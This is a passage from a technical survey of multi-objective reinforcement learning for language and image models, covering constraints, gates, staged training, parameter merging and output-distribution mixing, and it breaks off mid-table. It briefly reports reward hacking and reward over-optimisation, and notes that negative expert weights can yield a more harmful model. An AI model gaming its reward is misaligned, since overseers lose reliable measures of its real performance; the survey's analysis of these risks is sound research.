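With equal weights, the text reward dominated, as expected for a reward that varies a lot between images. APEX scored 0.05 lower on text accuracy but higher on the other three rewards, so it found a different trade-off rather than improving everything. The paper reports a hypervolume of 4.49 for APEX and 0.41 for equal weights, but this figure multiplies a single model's four improvements, so one small improvement lowers it sharply and exaggerates the difference. The comparison also changes the normalisation and the weights together, and normalising each reward separately might have restored most of the balance on its own. The same four scorers were used for training and evaluation, so the higher scores could include some reward hacking. Each result also comes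 from a single run.

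## Should one objective be met before another is pursued?

APEX changes its weights during training, but a high score on one reward can still make up for a low score on another. Developers often don't want this, because a short wrong answer to a mathematics problem is of little use and a clear explanation doesn't excuse dangerous instructions. Some methods therefore put one objective first. Constrained methods maximise one objective while keeping another above a minimum. Gated methods count one reward only if the output meets a standard on another. Staged training works on one objective at a time.

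### How a constraint sets the weights

Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward $J_1$ for which $J_2$ is at least $b$. The standard approach is to write both requirements as one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_1(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_2(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(b-J_2)\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy on $\mathcal{L}$ and updating the multiplier $\lambda$ with step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises while the second objective is below its floor and falls while that objective is above it.

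The earlier example with three answers shows how this works. The rewards are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C, the reference model is uniform, and the KL strength is 0.2. The floor on the second reward is 0.4, $\eta$ is 1, and the policy reaches its optimum after every update.

| Updates | Multiplier | Average reward 1 | Average reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
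| 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

For any fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, and its final value of 0.92 corresponds to weights of 0.52 and 0.48 with a KL strength of 0.10. Because the achievable averages form a convex set, a weighted sum can reach every trade-off that a constraint on averages can. The benefit of a constraint is that the developer specifies the result and training finds the weights. Without a KL penalty, equal weights also leave A and B tied, whereas a floor of 0.4 selects 60% A and 40% B.

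Convergence depends heavily on the step size. With $\eta=3$, the second reward in the example goes from 0.03 to 0.62, 0.10 and 0.82, and never settles. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes such oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common problems of Lagrangian methods. One proposed remedy is a modified update, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the final policy converges under it.

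### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses separately on each objective, and agreed with one another more often (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). They also marked each response as safe or unsafe.

The safety marks solve a problem with thresholds. Scores from the Bradley–Terry formula have no natural zero, so a limit on them has no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, with the loss

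$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_1)-C(y_2))+\log\sigma(s_1C(y_1))+\log\sigma(s_2C(y_2))\big]$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to at most $-d$, where a larger $d$ sets a stricter safety limit. But a low average can still include serious failures. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which meets any limit above that.

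*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

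The multiplier can also react slowly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that take images as well as text, uses the update $\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_kJ_C$, where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. If $\alpha=0.1$ and $J_C=1$, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 11% per update, but one of 0.1 by only 1%. The method estimates $J_C$ from a moving average, which reduces noise but adds delay.

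Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, adding prompts from deliberate attacks on the model starting in the second round. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also rated the final model more helpful. Each round used new data, so these figures don't show how much the constraint contributed.

A comparison of Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Penalties of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF. Some fixed penalty has the same optimum as the constraint, so the advantage must come from the path that training took, or from not testing any penalty between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

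### Caps and moving floors

A constraint can also limit a reward that no longer reflects quality once training raises it too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) proposed setting a threshold for each reward and using multipliers to adjust the rewards' weights during training.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the threshold for a single learned reward. The trainer first maximises the reward without a KL penalty and compares the scores with those of a more trusted evaluator. After several runs, the trainer sets the threshold at the most conservative point where the reward is still reliable. The final run brings the reward to that threshold while keeping the policy close to the reference model. If the reward must match the threshold exactly, the reward's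 multiplier can become negative, so that training lowers the reward when it is too high.

This procedure needs several extra training runs and an evaluator that the developer trusts more than the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlations between rewards change the point at which each one stops being useful, so caps set for each reward separately may fail when the rewards are combined.

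Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), from Agnihotri and colleagues, sets floors without any reward models. It measures each objective by the probability that people would prefer the policy's output to one from a comparison policy. A floor of 0.5 therefore has a clear meaning, which is that the model must do at least as well as the comparison policy on average. For given multipliers, the best policy has the exact form

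$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(p(y)+\textstyle\sum_k\lambda_kq_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p$ and $q_k$ are these probabilities for the main objective and the constrained ones, and $\tau$ is the KL strength. MOPO trains the model to imitate responses from a fixed dataset, with more weight on those that the best policy favours. It applies the floors to deliberately low estimates of $q_k$, because estimates from a limited dataset may be too optimistic.

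Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that the right floors are unknown in practice, so every few steps MOPO sets each floor to a fraction of the level a recent policy achieved. This limits how quickly an objective can decline, but not how far it can fall in total. With a fraction of 0.9, an objective at 0.60 could fall to 0.54 and then, once the floor is reset, to 0.49 without going below its floor at either step.

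In a test with three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO did better than PARM, a method that takes the user's weights as an input, on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but worse on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). Across five base models and four pairs of objectives, MOPO usually matched or beat the other methods, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Agnihotri and colleagues also required response lengths to stay within a range. The average length did, but individual responses could still fall outside it.

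### Constraints and GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that for constraints too, it matters whether terms are normalised before or after they are combined. If GRPO normalises the combined total, the real influence of constraint $k$ is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_{\text{total}}$ instead of $\lambda_k$. Raising one multiplier changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, which changes the influence of every other term. They avoid this by normalising each reward and constraint separately, as GDPO does with rewards.

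They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that processes images and text, to plan routes for a simulated car. The benchmark multiplies a score for progress and comfort by four pass-or-fail checks, such as causing no collisions and staying on the road. A single failure makes the whole score zero, so the benchmark itself counts progress and comfort only if the car passes all four checks.

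| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO with constraints, combined normalisation | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO with constraints, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with constraints | 0.737 | 0.536 |

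Training directly on the benchmark score made that score worse. If every plan in a group fails at least one check, all the scores are zero and GRPO gets no training signal, even if some plans are much safer than others. With constraints, each check provides its own signal.

However, the constrained model missed its targets. Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% compliance on three of the checks, but the best GRPO version stayed on the road in only 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones. With combined normalisation, the multiplier for the on-road check rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still fell short while progress along the route kept improving.

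On GSM8K, models were trained to minimise answer length, with constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole number. The 1.5B model reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.9% under GDPO at almost the same length. The 7B model reached 88.7%, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, but its answers were twice as long (257 tokens against 127), so part of that gain reflects a different trade-off between accuracy and length.

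### Gates

A gate applies to each output instead of an average. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde r_k=\begin{cases}r_k&\text{if } r_l\geq t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so reward $k$ counts only if reward $l$ reaches the threshold $t$. In their mathematics experiments, a model earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct. The table shows the total reward for each kind of answer.

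| Answer | No gate | No gate, length weight 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Lowering the weight on length reduces the reward for short wrong answers, while the gate removes it. This may explain why cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had so little effect on the 7B model, which could still earn the easy length reward without solving the problem.

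The gate also fixes the ranking in the earlier example with 16 answers, where GDPO placed a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If the one overlong answer is correct, seven of the eight correct answers earn the gated reward. A correct answer then scores 1.9 higher than a wrong one, and a short correct answer scores a further 2.0 higher.

The next table gives the results for the 7B model.

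| Test | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: accuracy | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME: over the limit | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC: accuracy | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| AMC: over the limit | 0.6% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad problems: accuracy | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Olympiad problems: over the limit | 1.1% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

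With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy above the model's 55.4% before training, although the gain over ungated GDPO is equivalent to only about one and a half of the test's 30 problems. The gate also led to more overlong answers. Accuracy was unchanged on the MATH test and fell by 0.4 points on Minerva. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on AMC and the olympiad problems.

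This length gate leaves the correctness reward in place for every answer, so the model can still learn which answers are right. The driving benchmark withholds all reward after a single failure, which probably explains why it was much harder to learn from. But on problems the model never solves, the gate provides no signal about length, so nothing discourages long answers.

*Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, describes an earlier gate that switches between two reward models. The combined reward was the safety score if the prompt belonged to a set of safety prompts or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. An unsafe answer therefore couldn't make up for its low safety score by being helpful, as it could with a weighted sum.

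Near its threshold, the switch can give a safer answer a lower reward. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a slightly safer answer that passes the threshold receives its helpfulness score, which might be only 0.05. Touvron and colleagues rescaled the scores afterwards, but this kept their order. On safety prompts, helpfulness didn't count, so a refusal could receive as high a reward as a safe and useful answer.

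### Training in stages

In staged training, the risk is that the model forgets the first objective while it learns the second. The exact solution for a KL penalty shows when this happens. If the second stage uses the model from the first stage as its reference, the final policy is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta_2}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta_1+r_2(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

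One stage of training on a weighted sum would produce this same policy, and the order of the separate stages doesn't affect it. But if the second stage penalises distance from the original model, the solution no longer depends on $r_1$.

In the example with three answers and a KL strength of 0.2, training on the first reward gives A a probability of 95%. If a second stage starts from this model and uses it as the reference, A and B end at 42% each. If the original model remains the reference, B ends at 95% and A at less than 1%, so the second stage almost completely undoes the training on the first objective.

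The order does matter when training relies on samples. After the first stage, B has a probability of only 0.6%, so a group of 16 outputs contains it about 10% of the time. The second stage may therefore make little progress because the answers it should favour rarely appear in the samples. Training also usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the length of each stage affects the final balance between the objectives.

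In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on an image generator with two opposed aims, keeping a picture looking the same and misleading an image classifier. They report that a weighted sum of the two led to unstable or degenerate results, since lowering image quality was an easy way to mislead the classifier. They instead gave each aim its own stage and its own differentiable reward.

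Developers' technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe both making one reward depend on meeting another objective and using a reward for only part of training. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) gives a bonus for short answers only when they are correct, and penalises long answers whether they are right or wrong. The developers trained without this length reward at first because it could slow early learning. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

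The reports differ on whether to train in separate stages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on reasoning first and on general abilities later. Scores on difficult mathematics and programming tests fell slightly during the later stages, which the Qwen team accepted in return for broader abilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, tool use and human preferences in one reinforcement learning stage to avoid forgetting. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps separate stages but also trains the model to imitate its earlier versions, which helps preserve what it has learned. These reports describe what developers chose to do without controlled comparisons, so they don't show which approach is best.

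### Ranking objectives within each step

MMPO, the method in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes the gradients in order of priority and removes from each one any part that lies along the gradients before it. The results are perpendicular directions $U$. MMPO then expresses the weighted gradient $g$ in these directions as $c=U^\top g$ and takes the step $Uc$.

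As written, this changes nothing, because the weighted gradient already lies in the space that the directions span, so $UU^\top g=g$. With the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the step is still (0.7, 0.2), which makes the second objective worse. Any difference must come from the next part of the method, which limits each component of $c$ to a range. The range comes from gradients for prompts with added instructions to be complete, accurate or thorough.

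Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages. MMPO scored 94.1% for completeness, 6.5 points more than GDPO, and avoided the late collapse they observed with GRPO and GDPO. But they also changed the data and smoothed the rewards, so the result is weak evidence for ranking gradients.

### Stability, thresholds and later changes

| Method | Main risk to stability | What the developer must set | Changing the trade-off after training |
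|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The multiplier oscillates or reacts too slowly | A floor or limit, usually on an average | Train again with a new threshold |
| Gate | Little or no signal if outputs rarely pass | A standard for each output | Train again with a new standard |
| Stages | The model forgets the earlier objective | The order, the length of each stage and the reference model | Repeat the later stages from a saved model |

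Thresholds are easiest to set when they have a clear meaning, such as requiring a correct answer or limiting violations to 1%. A threshold on a reward model's score can be as arbitrary as a weight. A threshold that can't be met is worse, because the multiplier on that constraint keeps rising until the main objective has almost no effect on training.

Constraints do help a developer plan a later change, because the multiplier at the optimum measures how much the main objective would gain if the floor were relaxed slightly. In the example, lowering the floor from 0.40 to 0.39 would raise the best value of the first reward minus its KL penalty by about 0.009. Changing the floor normally requires more training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead leaves the base model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates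 text.

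## Can models trained on single objectives be combined afterwards?

To avoid retraining whenever the trade-off changes, a developer can train a separate model, called an expert, for each objective and combine the experts later. The objectives then don't conflict during training, but they do when the developer combines the experts. The result depends on whether the developer combines the experts' parameters or their output distributions.

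### Averaging the parameters

Ramé and colleagues introduced the simplest method, Rewarded Soups, in 2023. Every expert starts from the same model and trains on one reward. The developer then averages the experts' parameters $\theta_i$ with the chosen weights:

$$\theta=\sum_iw_i\theta_i$$

Averaging the weights of models trained on single objectives produces one ordinary model, and changing the trade-off requires only a new average. DPO soups applies the same method to single-objective models trained with DPO.

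The experts need a shared starting point because very different parameters can compute the same function. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from attention, the operation that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next. Attention depends on a product $Q^\top K$ of two matrices. If one model has $Q$ and $K$ and another has $-Q$ and $-K$, the products are equal and the models behave identically. But averaging the two models gives zero for both matrices, which ruins the layer. Experts that start from the same model and stay near it are unlikely to be mismatched like this.

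The rewards must also stay high along the straight line between the experts' parameters. This is more likely after light training, because when the parameters move only slightly, the token scores change almost linearly with them, so averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging scores. The two are identical if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, as with the heads in MAH-DPO. For larger changes, Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy for a weighted reward may not be any average of the experts' parameters.

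In a simple example, a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the losses are $L_1=x^2+4y^2$ and $L_2=4(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2$. The experts, each trained on one loss, end at (0, 0) and (1, 1). In each row of the table, the two losses happen to be equal.

| Model | Parameters | Each loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two experts | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.25 |
| Average of two models trained on 80/20 and 20/80 mixtures | (0.72, 0.28) | 0.83 |
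| Repeated short training and averaging | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.84 |
| Best model for equal weights | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 |

The simple average is worse on both objectives than the best model for equal weights. Each loss is steep in a different parameter, and averaging does not account for this.

The second row follows the idea behind *Bone Soups* (2025), which trains models on combinations of the rewards before merging them. Training on skewed mixtures already balances the rewards to some extent, so the result depends less on the averaging. In a summarisation test with one reward for faithfulness and one for general preference, *Bone Soups* reports a clearly better front than Rewarded Soups. It had a lower hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt, but Rewards-in-Context had only six points on its front and gave poor control over the trade-off.

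### Merging repeatedly

The third row of the table corresponds to the approach of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, a paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2026. The method uses LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an update $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 16, the update has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training proceeds in rounds:

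1. Train one LoRA adapter per reward, in parallel and for a limited number of steps.
2. Average the adapters with the chosen weights.
3. Add the merged adapter to the base model's parameters.
4. Start the next round of adapters from this new base.

To explain why repetition helps, Chen and colleagues model each expert as maximising its reward minus $\frac{1}{2\eta}$ times its squared distance from the current base. They claim that the rounds converge to a point where the gradient of the average reward is zero, but this isn't true in general. When the base stops moving, the experts' gradients cancel, but each is measured at that expert's own position rather than at the base. In the two-parameter example, the largest $\eta$ that their theorem allows is 1/8, and the rounds settle at losses of 0.84. With an $\eta$ ten times smaller, they settle at 0.801. Many short rounds can therefore come close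 to the best compromise, but they reach it exactly only in the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and three rewards: GenEval, PickScore and the accuracy of text in the image.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| GenEval expert | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.65 |
| PickScore expert | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 |
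| Text expert | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Joint training on mixed prompts | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |
| MapReduce LoRA, four rounds | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |

A single merge lost much of what the experts learned, but repeated merging recovered most of it for GenEval and text. For PickScore, the merged model still kept only about half of the expert's gain. Joint training did slightly better than repeated merging on GenEval and text but gained much less on PickScore. On a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, MapReduce LoRA had the highest scores of the combined models on all three rewards. The abstract of *MapReduce LoRA* reports larger gains for Stable Diffusion (36.1%, 4.6% and 55.7%), but these include the effect of extra prompt tokens trained to imitate each expert.

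Chen and colleagues also varied the number of merges while keeping the total training steps fixed. Ten merges scored about 12% higher than one on GenEval, 11% higher on text and 2% higher on PickScore. The gains over four merges were only about 1% or less.

On the video generator HunyuanVideo, the merged model outscored each expert on that expert's own reward. It scored 4.81 for visual quality, against 4.37 for the visual expert, and 1.81 for motion quality, against 1.66 for the motion expert. However, training on either reward alone also raised the other, so these objectives reinforced each other more than they conflicted.

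Repeated merging makes the balance between objectives harder to change later. A user can choose new weights for the last round's adapters, but the earlier compromises are already part of the base model. Shifting the model far towards one objective may require repeating the earlier rounds.

### Mixing the output distributions

Combining the experts' probabilities has a firmer theoretical basis. Suppose each expert is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same KL strength $\beta$, so that $\pi_i(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}$. Raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

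$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_iw_i}\,e^{\sum_iw_ir_i(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\sum_iw_ir_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side, rescaled to sum to one, is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. This weighted geometric mean of the experts therefore gives the same policy as training on the weighted sum, without further training or access to the rewards.

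Suppose one expert assigns two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.3}=0.490$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.7}=0.374$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43.

The geometric mean differs from choosing an expert at random, which would give the ordinary average, (0.55, 0.45). The difference is larger in the earlier example with three answers and $\beta=0.2$. Each expert gives the compromise answer C a probability of 5%, so choosing an expert at random would also give C 5%. The geometric mean gives C 23% and the other answers 38% each, the same as training on the equally weighted sum.

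Each reward's influence on the mixture also depends on the KL strength $\beta$ used to train its expert. If one expert was trained with $\beta=0.1$ and the other with $\beta=0.2$, mixing them equally gives the first expert's reward twice the influence of the second's.

### Why the result is approximate for single tokens

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies the rule to one token at a time, because a language model can't list every possible answer and rescale their probabilities. At each position, the method multiplies the experts' weighted probabilities and picks the token with the highest product.

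Mixing one token at a time can differ from the correct mixture because the right probability for a token also depends on how much the experts disagree about what follows it. Suppose both experts give the first tokens $a$ and $b$ a probability of 50% each. After $a$, they agree on the rest of the answer. After $b$, there are two possible endings, and the experts give them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The geometric means of the endings' probabilities add up to 1 after $a$, but only to $2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.6$ after $b$. The exact mixture over whole answers gives $a$ a probability of $1/(1+0.6)=62.5\%$, while mixing one token at a time leaves it at 50%.

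Shi and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rule to tokens may reduce performance. They also bound the loss from imperfect experts when mixing whole answers rather than tokens. If every answer's log-probability is within $\mathcal L$ of its optimal value, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each trained or optimal expert is at most $C$, the mixture loses at most $2e^C\mathcal L$. The bound is useful only if the experts stay close to the reference model, since $2e^C$ is 5.4 for $C=1$ but about 44,000 for $C=10$.

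In tests with Llama-2-7B, multi-objective decoding generally achieved better trade-offs between objectives than Rewarded Soups on summarisation and dialogue. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Compared with retraining on the weighted sum, it generally did better on summarisation but worse when balancing harmlessness and humour.

The experts can differ in size as long as they share a tokenizer, the fixed list of tokens they use. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two general models of 13 billion parameters. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1% on a programming test, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. At nearly equal weights it scored 22.0%, lower than any of the three models alone. These experts were trained in different ways, so the derivation doesn't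 guarantee a good compromise between them.

The method also accepts negative weights, which creates a safety risk. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness expert a weight of 5 and a harmlessness expert a weight of −4. The harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness expert alone. Anyone who can run both experts can therefore make a more harmful model without training one.

### Blending image generators

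An image generator doesn't supply the probability of a finished image, so experts must be combined at the denoising steps. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) runs all the experts on the same noisy image, averages their predicted directions using the user's weights, and takes one denoising step.

Their derivation shows where the error enters. To maximise a reward $r$ with KL strength $\alpha$, the correction to the original model's direction depends on how the following quantity changes with the noisy image $x_t$:

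$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\mid x_t\big]$$

The expectation is over the finished images $x_0$ that the original model could produce from $x_t$. This quantity is not linear in the reward, so averaging the experts' corrections does not give the correction for the averaged reward. Diffusion Blend approximates it with $\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)/\alpha\mid x_t]$, which is linear.

Suppose a noisy image could become either of two equally likely images, with rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and $\alpha=1$. The exact quantity is 1.43 for each reward, so blending gives an average of 1.43. But both images have an averaged reward of 1, so the correct value for the averaged reward is 1. Blending therefore overvalues noisy images from which the experts would produce different images, just as the token rule overvalues $b$. Cheng and colleagues show that the error is smaller near the end of denoising, when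 little about the image remains uncertain, and can grow when the KL penalty is very weak.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a more general rule. Each expert's next state has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the weighted geometric mean of these distributions is also normal:

$$\sigma_w^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad\mu_w=\sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\mu_i$$

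If the variances are equal, $\mu_w$ is the ordinary weighted average that Diffusion Blend uses. Unlike Diffusion Blend, this rule does not require equal variances. An earlier method, DeRaDiff, already used the same sampling rule, so the contribution of Zhang and colleagues is the theory behind it.

They claim the rule has no approximation error, but this is true only for an objective they define themselves. Their objective scores each denoising step by the average final reward if the original model completed the image from there, minus a KL penalty for that step. Averages are linear in the reward, so the geometric mean of the experts is exactly optimal at each step. But Cheng and colleagues use this same average as an approximation, so choosing it as the objective still leaves an error relative to the usual objective, which concerns only the finished image.

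The claim also assumes that each expert is the exact optimum for the step-level objective, but in the experiments Zhang and colleagues trained the experts with DPOK, an existing reinforcement learning method with a different objective. The unequal variances came from a sampler setting, not from the rewards. The setting was 1.0 for the aesthetics expert and 0.8 for the ImageReward expert. If it scales the standard deviation, as it does in the usual sampler, the ImageReward expert has about 61% of the influence on the mean at equal weights.

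Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects. The table shows results at equal weights.

| Experiment | Method | ImageReward | Aesthetics | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Before training | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rewarded Soups | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
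| Cheng and colleagues | Diffusion Blend, one random expert per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Retraining on the weighted sum | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Before training | 0.22 | −0.15 | 5.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewarded Soups | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Step-level method | 0.61 | 0.26 | 10.1 |

Scores from the two experiments aren't comparable, because the untrained model scored differently in each. Within each experiment, mixing the denoising steps clearly did better than averaging parameters. At equal weights, Diffusion Blend also matched the total reward of retraining, but it was slightly behind at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Diffusion Blend and the step-level method have not been compared directly.

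The version that uses one random expert per step avoids most of the extra computation. It picks each expert with probability equal to its weight, so the directions average out over many steps. This works for images because each step changes the picture only slightly.

### Training the parts to work together

The experts in these methods never encounter one another during training. PRISM, the method of Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combines the policies throughout training. It has one positive policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and a single negative policy $\pi^-$ for outputs that fail on any reward:

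$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\frac{\prod_k\pi_k^+(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^\gamma},\qquad\sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

This is the same geometric mean with one negative weight, which pushes the mixture away from failures. The method combines the policies' scores for each token, as in multi-objective decoding.

The negative policy's advantage is $c-\big(\prod_k\sigma(\hat A_k)\big)^{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of rewards, $\hat A_k$ is an output's advantage on reward $k$ and $c$ is a constant. If $c=0.5$, an output with an advantage of 0 on both rewards gives the negative policy an advantage of 0, while one with advantages of 2 and −2 gives it 0.18. The negative policy therefore learns to produce outputs with one serious failure even when their advantages average zero.

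PRISM differs from merging finished models in two main ways. First, all the policies share one language model, and a short trainable prefix selects each policy. The positive policies all update the shared parameters, so their gradients can still conflict, while the negative policy updates only its prefix. Second, the policies train on outputs generated by their mixture, which also serves as the reference for the next update.

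Liang and colleagues argue that one training run covers every set of weights, because the formulas for the separate policies don't contain the weights. That holds for a single update, but over many updates the reference depends on the weights used to generate the earlier outputs, so the final policies probably work best near those weights.

The experiments compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO on the sum or product of the rewards. The largest gain was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where PRISM's overall score was 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of this gain came from following the required answer format more often. On GPQA, the harder test, 81% of PRISM's answers had the correct format, compared with 28% for the best competing method, while accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 30.8%.

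The reported gain of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to reflect an arithmetic error. PRISM's GPQA average is given as 58.45, but its three components average 47.62. Using the latter figure would reduce the overall gain to about 2.6 points. The gain for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.6 points.

On tool use with the 3B model, PRISM had slightly better formatting than GDPO, scored higher on one measure of accuracy (53.5% against 52.1%) and matched it on the other. When each policy generated its own training outputs instead of using the mixture, both accuracy measures fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points. PRISM also scored a little higher on helpfulness and harmlessness in all three dialogue tests. Liang and colleagues did not compare it with separately trained experts combined by multi-objective decoding, so the benefit of training the policies together is uncertain.

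### What combining models costs

The table gives the costs for $M$ objectives. A pass is one run of the network for a token or a denoising step.

| Method | Training | Held in memory during generation | Computation during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One run per weighting | One model | One pass |
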